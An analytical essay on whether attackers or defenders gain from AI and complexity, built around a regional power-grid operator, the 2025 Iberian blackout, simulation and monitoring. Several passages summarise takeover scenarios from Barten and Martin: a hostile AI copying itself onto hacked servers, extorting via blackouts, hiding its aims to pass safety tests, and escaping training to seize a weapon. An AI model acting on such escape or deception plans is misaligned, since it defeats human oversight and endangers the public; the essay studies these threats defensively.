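Defenders also have to protect their systems while keeping them running. As an example of what a bad patch can do, Lohn cites a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. The grid operator can't restart its control software every time a patch arrives, and several managers may have to approve a restart. A crash matters much less to an attacker, though it may expose them.

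The law also restricts defenders more than attackers. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) asks whether AI that obeys its owners could stop a hostile AI of similar power. The hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked servers and pay helpers with stolen money. The defensive AI would have to act lawfully, because its owners would be liable for its actions. A private security company could protect the grid operator's own network but could do little outside it. Police could act only after a crime and only in their own territory. If the operator traced the attack to a server abroad, it would have to ask someone else to switch the server off, and the attack would continue in the meantime.

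Barten and Martin acknowledge that the lawful side may have more money and staff, more public credibility, and help from the authorities. Governments could also give defensive AI more freedom to act, though Barten and Martin warn that such rules could be dangerous and hard to pass.

### Fifty ways in

An attacker could enter the operator's network through remote-access accounts, suppliers' software, maintenance laptops or careless staff. Suppose there are 50 such entry points, each with a 99% chance of withstanding a determined attempt, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 hold is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of getting in. To cut that to 5%, the operator would have to reduce each entry point's chance of failure about tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%.

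But getting into the office network isn't enough to cause a blackout. The attacker may still have to cross into the control network, gain the right to issue commands, work out which commands do damage, and defeat the equipment that disconnects a line before it burns. If each of these four barriers stops the attacker half of the time, together they reduce the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 2.5%, even though each is far weaker than the entry points.

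Lohn points out that attackers have to get past every defence in a campaign, but can keep launching campaigns until one succeeds. The result depends heavily on how much they lose when a campaign fails. The table assumes that earlier campaigns don't affect the attacker's chances in the next one, because software and staff change in between.

| Barriers after entry | One campaign | Twenty campaigns, attacker never expelled | Unlimited campaigns, each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack |
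|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | over 99.9% | 57% |
| Two | 10% | 88% | 18% |
| Four | 2.5% | 39% | 5% |

With four barriers, an attacker that can fail unnoticed twenty times succeeds 39% of the time. Halving the failure rate of every entry point reduces this only to 24%. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of ending the attack, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time, however long it keeps trying. In this example, the operator gains more from catching failed attempts than from strengthening its outer defences.

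The entry points are probably not independent. If all 50 used the same remote-access software and that software were the only weakness, they would all hold 99% of the time and all fail together the other 1%. The inner barriers might share the same flaw, creating a common-mode failure. Lohn distinguishes weaknesses that developers repeat in many places from weaknesses in one component on which much else depends. His example of the second kind is the flaw in Log4j, software that a great many other programs used. Sometimes there are hardly any inner barriers. Heartbleed, for example, let attackers read other people's private data from websites because the servers that users had to reach also held that data.

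### What defenders can do that attackers can't

In a land war, defenders can dig trenches and lay mines. Lohn argues that defenders of a computer network have even more control over their terrain, since people built all of it and can rebuild it. The grid operator decides which networks connect and what they record. It can use powerful machines to search its own software for flaws, whereas an intruder would risk being noticed if it tried to scan or copy a gigabyte of that software. The operator can also tell other operators at once about any attack it discovers, but attackers who share a new technique risk teaching it to defenders.

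Attackers usually have to work in secret as well. The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that a hacker depends on the victim's own systems to do the damage and has to stay hidden at least until the damage occurs. A victim who discovers the hacker can cancel the stolen passwords, fix the flaw and delete the malicious software.

These advantages help only defenders who use them. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's offensive hacking team, claiming that his team took the time to know a target's network better than the people who designed and secured it. Joyce explained that the defenders knew which technologies they had meant to install, while his team knew which ones were actually in use. The grid operator could study its own network the same way, openly and with the manuals, but it may never have made the time.

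Defenders can also recover from attacks. After a blackout, the operator can restore power, find out what happened and fix the weakness. It can withstand many successful attacks as long as it can recover from each one. Manual controls help operators recover, but CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Lohn's study, warns in its summary that organisations adopting AI may remove them. An operator that replaced its field crews with software would save money but have fewer ways to restart the grid.

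The saying that attackers need to succeed only once is true only when one success achieves the attacker's aim and the defenders can't undo it.

### Breaking the grid or running it

Attackers' aims vary a great deal, and a bigger aim isn't always harder to achieve. An essay in The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risk, argues that the balance between offence and defence depends on who is fighting whom and for what. In its invented example, an invader has to spend three times as much as the defender to take half of a mountainous country, but only as much as the defender to take all of it, because the defender's small population can't cover the whole territory.

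The most important difference for complexity is whether an attacker wants disruption or control. An attacker that wants disruption can settle for any of many bad outcomes. Lohn imagines one that strikes a police station, a dam, the electric grid and a fire department at the same time, hoping that at least one attack works. If each attack has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 59% of the time. With the same odds, an attacker that had to capture all four would succeed 0.16% of the time.

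Cascades increase this difference. If a disruptive attacker brings down one power line and the overload spreads to a second city, the attacker gets a second blackout with no extra work. It doesn't need to predict the cascade, so the limits on forecasting barely affect it. The operator's staff, meanwhile, have to work out what is happening while the failure spreads. The interactive complexity and tight coupling that Perrow blamed for normal accidents almost entirely favour this attacker.

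An attacker that wants control, by contrast, needs the grid to do particular things, such as supply one city and cut off another, and to keep doing them. It probably also needs electricity for its own computers, so a cascade could shut it down along with its victims. Lohn notes that an attacker trying to stay inside a network may have to break in again every time the defenders remove it. If it takes over, it in effect inherits the defender's job, because it has to balance supply and demand every second with the old equipment and a staff that may resist.

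Past cyberattacks suggest that precise control is hard to combine with speed and severe damage. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues from the Russo-Ukrainian conflict that hackers who gain in one of these tend to lose in the others. In a later Lawfare article, Maschmeyer explains that hackers work by making systems behave unexpectedly, which carries a high risk of unintended consequences. An attacker seeking disruption can accept that risk much more easily than one seeking control. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer overlooks several factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited strategic value. Maschmeyer's evidence also comes from human hackers, and a much more skilful attacker might face a milder trade-off.

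Attackers face further difficulties when they try to cause physical damage. Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective, according to the Belfer Center brief. Slayton concludes more generally that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure rather than information. This is encouraging for grid operators, but Stuxnet had to sabotage particular machines in a particular way, and causing a blackout anywhere in a region may be much easier.

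An attacker might also use disruption to gain control. Barten and Martin describe a "blitz" in which an AI attacks power, finance and communications to cause chaos and extort resources. It then pays or blackmails people to carry out tasks or build robots. Complexity would help the AI cause chaos but hinder the rest of the plan. Extortion also needs a fair amount of control, because victims have little reason to pay an attacker that can't stop the damage.

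### The "single domain theorem"

Defenders often hope that several imperfect layers of protection will together be strong enough, since one layer may stop a threat that slips through a hole in another. This is called the Swiss cheese model. Barten and Martin illustrate it with a fictional AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its safety tests while hiding its aim of expanding its control over a network. Separate monitoring systems detect unusual traffic and heavy use of computing power, and human operators isolate the AI in time. Because the example is invented, it isn't evidence that real layers would work.

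According to the "single domain theorem", a layered defence fails as a whole if an attacker can beat the defenders in just one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. In the example given, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It then fires the weapon and threatens to do so again.

The theorem is true almost by definition, since it assumes that victory in one domain is enough. It is a useful warning against averaging defences across domains, because excellent computer security can't compensate for having no protection against a lethal engineered virus. But it doesn't establish that such a decisive domain exists. Even in Barten and Martin's example, the AI has to escape, deceive somebody, reach a working weapon and then make its threat credible. They recognise that defenders can put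 a layer of protection at each step. They also estimate, speculatively, that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyberspace.

The regional grid is probably not a sufficient domain in this sense. A blackout could kill people and cause enormous losses, but the national government and its army would still exist. The greater danger is that many other protections depend on electricity. A hospital, a police force and a monitoring centre all need the grid once their backup generators run out of fuel, so they are less separate as layers of defence than they may look. Barten and Martin don't discuss this case, but it suggests that layered defences may fail through a shared dependency more often than through one decisive domain.

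### When both sides invest more

AI will probably let both sides search for weaknesses much faster. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In one of its models, a system has *N* hidden software flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defenders find and fix *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so as long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

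Suppose the operator's software has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can expect 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Equal increases in both sides' efforts therefore help the attacker at first and the defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. A front has ten points, and each side can place at most one unit of troops at each point. The attacker needs a local advantage of more than two to one to break through. When each side has two units in total, the defender spreads them thinly and the attacker concentrates on two points, so the equivalent of 1.2 units gets through. When each side has five, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and nothing gets through.

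The defenders eventually win because they can cover every weakness, and fully covering a weakness stops attacks there. Missile defence may never achieve full cover. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target and both sides fire 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If both fire 100, ten get through. The defenders can't just keep adding interceptors, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

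Whether the grid operator can cover every weakness depends on what counts as a weakness. A list of software flaws is finite and might be manageable, but the accidents Perrow describes arise from combinations of faults. A network of 1,000 components has about 500,000 possible pairs of faults and 166 million possible sets of three. Most would do no harm, but the operator doesn't know in advance which ones would. Applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to combinations is an inference from their work, and it suggests that complexity may keep a defender in the early stage, where more effort by both sides helps the attacker. The attacker has to search the same combinations but needs to find only a few dangerous ones.

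The outcome also depends on whether the two sides find the same things. Lohn imagines a defender that has blocked a million likely techniques and a weaker attacker that knows a thousand. If they search at random, the attacker may know one that the defender missed. If the defender finds everything the attacker finds and more, it has blocked every technique the attacker knows. In their own checks, Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defence benefits when discoveries overlap. They suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human experts do, which would help an operator that used tools similar to the attacker's.

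Their model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find and that no new ones appear. Neither assumption holds for a grid operator, which may know about a flaw for months before it can safely install the fix and adds new equipment every year. The model also covers only a single round. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* takes a similar view of the long run, expecting AI to give attackers short-term opportunities and defenders the lasting advantage. But that advantage would do little for defenders who suffer an irreversible defeat before they gain it.

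### Has the balance ever changed?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, even when technology does. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to his essay, examines his evidence that the share of people who die in wars shows no clear trend over several centuries. Tabarrok suggests the balance is stable because attackers usually have to defend themselves as well, so anyone who invents a powerful weapon soon has to invent protection against it.

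Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, as the reply points out, because strong defences can prolong a war and make it deadlier, as they did in the First World War. That war is also a fairly clear case of the balance changing, since Garfinkel and Dafoe report the common view that machine guns and barbed wire had made conquest in Europe much harder. The reply adds that the deadliest wars have become worse since 1600. One reader suggests this is because countries used to fight many separate wars and now fight fewer, larger ones at the same time. If so, the change partly reflects tighter coupling between countries rather than deadlier weapons.

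Even a stable average wouldn't protect people if the attacker needed only a temporary advantage. Many states have destroyed or permanently conquered their neighbours. The advantage that let them do so may not have lasted, but their victims did not recover.

Tabarrok's explanation for the stability might also fail for an AI. The reply gives the example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere, which would threaten all humans but leave the AI largely unharmed if it no longer needed human labour. Electricity is different because computers need it too. An attacker that still relied on the public grid would have to protect the grid from the cascades it started and would need people to repair the lines. Once the attacker had its own power stations and machines to maintain them, it could let the grid fail.

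## Can defenders use AI to simulate their own institutions?

The regional grid operator has to find its worst weaknesses before it can fix them. It can look for them by simulating substation outages on a computer, since it can't switch off real substations to see what happens. Grid operators run such simulations routinely, so the grid is a good example for examining what AI might add.

### One fault at a time

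The standard method is contingency analysis. The software starts from the current state of the network, including which lines are connected, how much power each generator produces and how much customers use. It removes one component, recalculates the power flows, and checks whether any line now carries too much power or any voltage leaves its permitted range. Then it puts the component back and removes the next one. A network that passes every check meets the N-1 criterion, meaning it can lose any one of its N components and keep running.

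The accidents Perrow describes start with a combination of small faults, but N-1 analysis removes only one component at a time. The operator could simulate removing two or three at once, but the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. The times in this table assume 1,000 components and a tenth of a second per case on one processor.

| Components removed | Cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | under 2 minutes |
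| Two | 499,500 | 14 hours |
| Three | 166,167,000 | 6 months |
| Four | about 41 billion | 131 years |

A thousand processors would check all the triples in under five hours, but demand and generation change all day, so the results would be out of date by then. Control-room tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. In five minutes, the thousand processors could check every pair but fewer than 2% of the triples.

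AI can speed this up with a surrogate model, a neural network trained on many runs of the full simulation to estimate the result of a new case almost instantly. The operator screens every combination with the surrogate and runs the full simulation only on those it flags as dangerous. Suppose the surrogate is a thousand times faster, catches 99% of dangerous triples and wrongly flags one harmless triple in a thousand. The thousand processors could screen all the triples and recheck the flagged ones in well under a minute.

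If one triple in 100,000 were dangerous, there would be about 1,660 of them, and the surrogate would miss about 17. Those 17 would probably be unusual, since a neural network tends to do worst on cases unlike its training examples.

Even a perfect search would cover only the faults that the model represents. Removing a component is a crude way to represent a fault, because real components can also respond too slowly, have the wrong settings or switch off when they should stay on. The order in which these faults happen can matter too.

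### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by a panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

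High-voltage lines that carry little power push the voltage up. Generators can bring it down by absorbing reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that Spanish staff switched on and off by hand. Demand was low that day, as is common in spring, and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had left some lines disconnected to keep the voltage down.

The trouble began with oscillations, in which voltages and power flows swing back and forth across a large area. One started at 12:03 and another at 12:19. A Spanish government committee found that Red Eléctrica responded according to a protocol it had agreed with its French counterpart. It cut exports to France and reconnected lines, ten over the course of the morning. This calmed the oscillations but left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. The oscillations had also briefly pushed the voltage too low, so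 staff had switched off eight voltage-lowering reactors. Between 12:26 and 12:28 they switched on five reactors. They also ordered a gas plant to start, but the quickest one available in the south needed an hour and a half.

At 12:32 the voltage began to climb across the network. At one substation it rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. Spanish rules required large wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. These plants were reducing their output, so they absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed more of it absorbed. Then protective equipment began to disconnect generators.

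| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar power disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

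Each disconnection removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and triggered the next one. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade magazine's account of the full report, explains that the automatic defences cut off customers as designed. But engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, and EPRI points out that cutting off customers can make high voltage worse.

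### What the planners had simulated

Spain's planners had run simulations for that day. Red Eléctrica (2025) says it calculated as usual which power stations had to run, "always assuming" that all of them would meet their legal obligations. But several large conventional power stations failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and some generators' protective settings disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Strategic Energy, a trade publication, reports that one of the ten units scheduled to control voltage had dropped out the day before because of a fault, and that Red Eléctrica didn't replace it.

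Outsiders can't easily tell how much else the planners had considered. EPRI notes that the investigation reports it reviewed, which go up to October 2025, don't describe the network the planners studied or identify the disconnected lines they expected to bring back. The planners may or may not have studied a morning with ten extra lines connected. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and both had an interest in how people judged Red Eléctrica's planning.

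Checking more combinations of failures would probably not have been enough to foresee this blackout, although Red Eléctrica is right that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". A program that removed every possible set of three components would still have modeled the remaining power stations as following the rules. The planners needed a more accurate description of how each plant behaved. They also needed to simulate their own emergency measures, because the ones used to damp the oscillations helped cause the high voltage.

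With better information, simulation was useful. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) cites simulations by other members of the expert panel in which the blackout doesn't happen if the conventional plants absorb more reactive power. That result suits Red Eléctrica, but POWER also reports that the panel's simulations found that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. Simulation can also save a defender a great deal of money by showing that a remedy wouldn't work. The panel tested a popular alternative, keeping more heavy spinning machinery connected so that the grid's frequency would change more slowly. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that this would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with Europe's.

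People still dispute whether anyone should have seen the blackout coming. Red Eléctrica calls it unforeseeable. The head of the power companies' association disagrees in Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), saying that Red Eléctrica had failed to correct a known weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings. According to EPRI, on the evening of 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in the southwest rose by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, passed 440 kilovolts in places, and led some of the grid's users to disconnect. This was a warning that voltage could rise out of control within minutes, although nobody could have foreseen the exact sequence of 28 April from it. It partly supports Kroll and colleagues, who argue that people usually know of the hazards before a disaster.

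### Banks and war games

Much of what an attacker would exploit is human behavior, so the grid operator would want to know how its staff would react to a false alarm, whether its suppliers would keep working through a crisis, and how long its customers would stay calm.

Bank regulators face a comparable problem and use stress tests. The US Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and calculates how much each large bank would lose. A bank passes if it would still have enough capital at the end. The test can miss risks that its scenarios leave out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates caused heavy losses on its bonds, but the Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time combined a recession with very low short-term rates. The bank hadn't yet taken the test anyway, because it had grown so recently.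 Its depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, much faster than supervisors expected from earlier bank runs.

War games include human behaviour by having people play the parts. In 2002 the US military held a huge exercise called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the US side couldn't intercept them, then launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats that sank 16 simulated warships. The exercise had exposed the kind of weakness that war games are meant to find, but the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next so that the planned programme could continue.

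War games are slow and expensive, so an organisation can run only a few. It might use language models to run thousands overnight, with a different attack each time. This would help only if the models behaved enough like the people they replaced.

### How well language models imitate people

The most encouraging result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and prompted it to answer questions as that person. The main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on Americans' attitudes and behaviour. The model's answers matched the participants' about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The model was therefore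 about 85% as accurate at predicting the participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them.

A later, broader test was much less favourable. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng and colleagues used extensive personal data to build language-model copies of members of an American survey panel, then compared the copies with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a copy's answers and its human's answers averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer or the group's average.

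The two studies used different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since attitudes a person has just discussed for two hours should be easier to predict than reactions to a new situation. An attack would be new to almost everyone at the grid operator.

Peng and colleagues also found that the copies' answers varied less than the humans' did. This matters more for security than for market research. A company choosing a new product mostly cares about typical customers, but an attacker looks for the one employee in a thousand who will read out a password over the phone. A simulation that makes everyone a little more average will tend to leave that employee out, so the operator will think its staff are safer than they are.

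Language models have similar trouble simulating experts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their responses were similar overall, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did. For now, the operator could use such simulations to generate ideas for attacks and rehearse its procedures, but it would be unwise to trust the percentages they produce.

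### Missing data

Defenders can't simulate a dependency they don't know about. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) describes how gaps in the records hampered the Spanish investigation. Local network operators had no actual production data for generators below one megawatt, mostly rooftop solar panels. Several plant owners said they had no fault records. Even with months to investigate, the experts never established why some generators disconnected.

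People discovered other dependencies only when something stopped working. POWER reports that telephone systems failed at generators and local network companies, which slowed efforts to restore power. A map showing only the grid's electrical equipment would not have included those telephone systems.

More capable AI could help a lot here. It could estimate rooftop solar output from the weather and the flows at nearby substations. It could also check every plant's protective settings against the rules, and search contracts and maintenance logs for suppliers that several safeguards share. This work is tedious for people, and it would have addressed at least one of the weaknesses in Spain. But AI can't analyze fault data that no device recorded, and private owners may refuse to share the records they have. A law requiring them to share their settings might achieve more than a better model, though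 an attacker willing to steal the data wouldn't need to wait for that law.

### Events that have never happened

A grid operator has hardly any total collapses to compare its model with, whereas weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, of Comillas university in Spain, note that the most serious earlier incidents in the country's mainland system, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, did not black out the whole peninsula. Simulations that reproduce the 2025 blackout are reassuring, but predicting the next failure would be a much harder test, because the builders of these simulations already knew what had happened.

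Recovery plans have the same problem. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the process for restoring power. A complete test would require deliberately blacking out the country. During the real restoration, crews tried to restart several regions from their own power stations, but according to POWER the attempts failed in Galicia, Toledo, Andalusia and elsewhere. Those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

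The operator can still check its model against smaller events. A model that failed to reproduce the voltage surge of 22 April would have needed correcting, and a power grid produces many minor disturbances every year. AI could compare the model with all of them and adjust it continuously. But a model that is right about a thousand small disturbances can be wrong about a large one, because some equipment does nothing until the voltage passes a threshold. If that equipment has the wrong settings, data from ordinary days won't reveal the error, however intelligent the AI analysing them. Engineers can instead test the equipment directly, one plant at a time.

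The operator therefore can't say how likely a simulated disaster is, but can still act on the result. If the model shows that three faults would together black out a city, engineers can check each step and add slack where the chain looks plausible, without agreeing on a probability.

### Opponents outside the model

An intelligent attacker will look for whatever the model leaves out. An AI that plays the attacker in a simulation of power flows can disconnect lines, but it can't bribe an engineer if the simulation doesn't include engineers. The attacker may also feed the operator false measurements, which would make even a well-built model misrepresent the real network.

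AI would make the simulated opponent more inventive. The operator could ask a language model to propose attacks that the simulation doesn't include, then have engineers add the plausible ones. This should work well against human attackers and against AI no better than the operator's own. As Lohn's point about overlap implies, a defender that finds everything its attacker can find has little to fear from the attacker's ideas. But a superintelligent attacker would presumably think of methods that the operator's AI didn't. Better AI narrows that gap only if the defenders' AI improves faster than the attacker's, whereas it improves defenders' maps of their own institutions regardless of what the attacker does.

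The attacker's model of the defenders will have gaps too, since the attacker may lack their records and can't practise on a real national collapse. But an attacker that only wants disruption can act on a model that identifies one real weakness, even if the rest of the model is wrong.

### If the attacker steals the model

The better the operator's model becomes, the more an attacker would gain by stealing it, because a detailed model contains settings, connections and staff procedures that an outsider would otherwise need months to discover. Theft of the operator's search results would be worse, because they list the most damaging combinations of faults.

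A stolen model would also let the attacker rehearse its irreversible steps. In the earlier example of a twenty-step plan with five such steps, rehearsing on a perfect copy of the target would raise the attacker's chance of success from 75% to 95%. A real model would be less accurate, so the gain would be smaller.

The operator can make theft harder by keeping the model on computers with no outside connection, or by dividing it so that no single team holds all of it. Both precautions make the model less useful. An isolated model can't receive live data, so it will soon be out of date, and a divided model can miss dangerous interactions, which often cross the boundaries between teams. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. The public version of the Spanish government's report omits some graphs and the names of many plants and substations. These omissions give an attacker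 less help, but they also keep independent engineers from fully checking the analysis.

Stealing the list does the most damage while the weaknesses on it remain unfixed. If the operator's AI finds a dangerous combination in an afternoon but the operator takes two years to fix it, an attacker who steals the list can exploit that combination until then.

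## Can AI monitoring catch an attack before failures spread?

However well the regional grid operator simulates its network, it will miss some weaknesses and leave others unfixed, so it also has to detect attacks while they are happening.

Suppose someone logs into a substation's controls from a maintenance account at three in the morning. The login leaves a record, which is the signal. Detection happens when software or a person flags that record as suspicious. Diagnosis means working out whether an engineer is doing a night repair or an intruder has stolen the password. Someone then has to decide whether to lock the account, which could interrupt a real repair, and carry out that decision. The operator stops the attack only if all this takes less time than the intruder needs to do serious damage.

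AI mainly reduces the time it takes to detect and diagnose an attack. It can read every log as it arrives and compare a strange login with repair schedules, past behaviour and events elsewhere on the network. It helps less with deciding how to respond, which depends on who has authority and how much disruption they will risk. The response may also have to wait for machinery to start. On the day of the Iberian blackout, one gas plant needed an hour and a half.

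The slow human steps therefore limit how much time AI can save. If detection takes 6 hours, diagnosis 48, the decision 4 and the action 2, the response takes 60 hours. AI that made detection and diagnosis ten times faster would cut this to 11.4 hours, and a hundredfold speedup would cut it to 6.5. Speeding them up further could never bring the total below 6 hours, because the decision and action would still take that long.

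### A thousand false alarms

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the operator's systems record a million events a day, of which one is hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms and one true one each day. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the operator needs about ten analysts working full shifts to find one hostile event a day.

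The detector would have to flag only about one harmless event in a million, instead of about one in a thousand, for half of its alarms to be real. Raising its catch rate would barely help, because it already catches nearly all attacks.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes how the South Wales police used face recognition at 15 public events. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope by having people check every alarm carefully, but he doubts that an officer with a body camera could do so while confronting someone who might be armed.

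AI can also reduce the problem by combining alarms. Suppose the thousand false alarms fall at random across 10,000 accounts and devices. If the operator calls in a person only when three alarms concern the same account on the same day, chance alone will cause about three calls every two days. If the operator waits for five alarms, chance will cause about one call every three and a half years. An intruder who took six hostile actions through one account in a day would almost certainly trigger a call.

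In practice, though, false alarms aren't random, because one badly configured laptop can set off a hundred of them. AI could learn to discount that laptop's alarms, but then the laptop would be a good place for an intruder to hide. A patient attacker could also spread its actions over many accounts and weeks. Waiting for the fifth alarm also means letting the first four actions go ahead.

### Does adding safeguards make a system safer?

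The operator could add a second detector to check the first, and then a third, but in Perrow's theory each would be another part that can interact with the rest. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who had applied Perrow's theory to accidents with nuclear weapons, extended the argument to security guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan gave three reasons why this could backfire. A new guard might be working for the attackers and defeat the other protections from inside, which Sagan treated as a common-mode error. Guards might be less watchful because they expect their colleagues to be watching. And managers who feel better protected might take bigger risks.

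The first effect could apply to AI monitors. Suppose, for example, that each monitor independently misses an attack 10% of the time and has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets the attacker in regardless of the other monitors.

| Monitors | Chance that all miss the attack | Chance that at least one lets the attacker in | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
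| Two | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Four | 0.01% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

With these invented numbers, the operator should stop at two monitors. If each monitor had a one in 10,000 chance of containing such a flaw, the best number would be four. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason for the operator to consider the risk each safeguard adds, and the right number of safeguards depends on how large that risk is.

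The evidence for these effects is thin. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions. Matthew Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, describes some evidence from interviews that extra security had harmful side effects at some American nuclear plants after 2001. Bunn points out that such arguments show plants should think carefully about the number of guards, but don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

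A rival group of researchers studied organisations that run hazardous technology with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues looked at nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich summarises five habits that Karl Weick and others drew from this work on "high-reliability organisations":

- Staff study near misses and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they may be overlooking something.
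- The organisation employs people with different training, so that it hears several explanations of any odd event.
- A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what the whole system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising together when something surprises them.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of anomalies go round the whole organisation instead of up a fixed chain.

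These researchers also argue that a flexible organisation can move authority up or down as the situation changes, according to *Machine Failing*, an article on military accidents in the Texas National Security Review. This is their answer to Perrow's claim that an organisation can't be centralised and decentralised at once.

Their best evidence is the safety record of organisations such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines. These records are impressive, but they can't show how likely a rare disaster is. An organisation that suffered a disaster once every ten years on average would have a 5% chance of getting through 30 years without one. Thirty clean years therefore make that rate unlikely, but they would be unsurprising if disasters happened every 50 years on average. The researchers also chose organisations that were already doing well, and others may be unable to copy them.

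Perrow's side relies on detailed cases. In 1979, computers reported a huge Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. *Machine Failing* traces the false alert to training data that entered the warning system at the same time as a brief circuit failure. Perrow's view is supported by the fact that nobody could reasonably have predicted that coincidence. But nobody launched a missile, so a high-reliability researcher could count the same event as a success. Both theories are hard to disprove, because Perrow's supporters can likewise say that a safe organisation hasn't run long enough to have an accident.

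Neither side studied attackers. The habit of reporting small oddities should help against intruders as well as accidents, since an intrusion often begins with one. Letting anyone halt operations is riskier, because an intruder with a stolen account could halt them too.

Dietterich wants AI systems to adopt the same five habits. The systems should monitor their own behaviour and the staff's, and combine several different models so that one model's error matters less. He would also let an AI halt operations when it detects overconfidence or complacency in the team. He thinks nobody should deploy AI in a risky setting where the people around it can't be highly reliable. That would rule out AI in some of the places that most need help.

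### When the safeguard fails

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario without power. It began with line failures in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The trade publication IT World Canada reports that official investigators thought a software failure at the company "may have contributed significantly." The program that should have alerted FirstEnergy's control room had stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. without the operators knowing. A backup computer took over the stalled program and then failed too. Neighbouring companies phoned about lines that had gone down, but the operators saw no alarms and assumed that their network was working properly.

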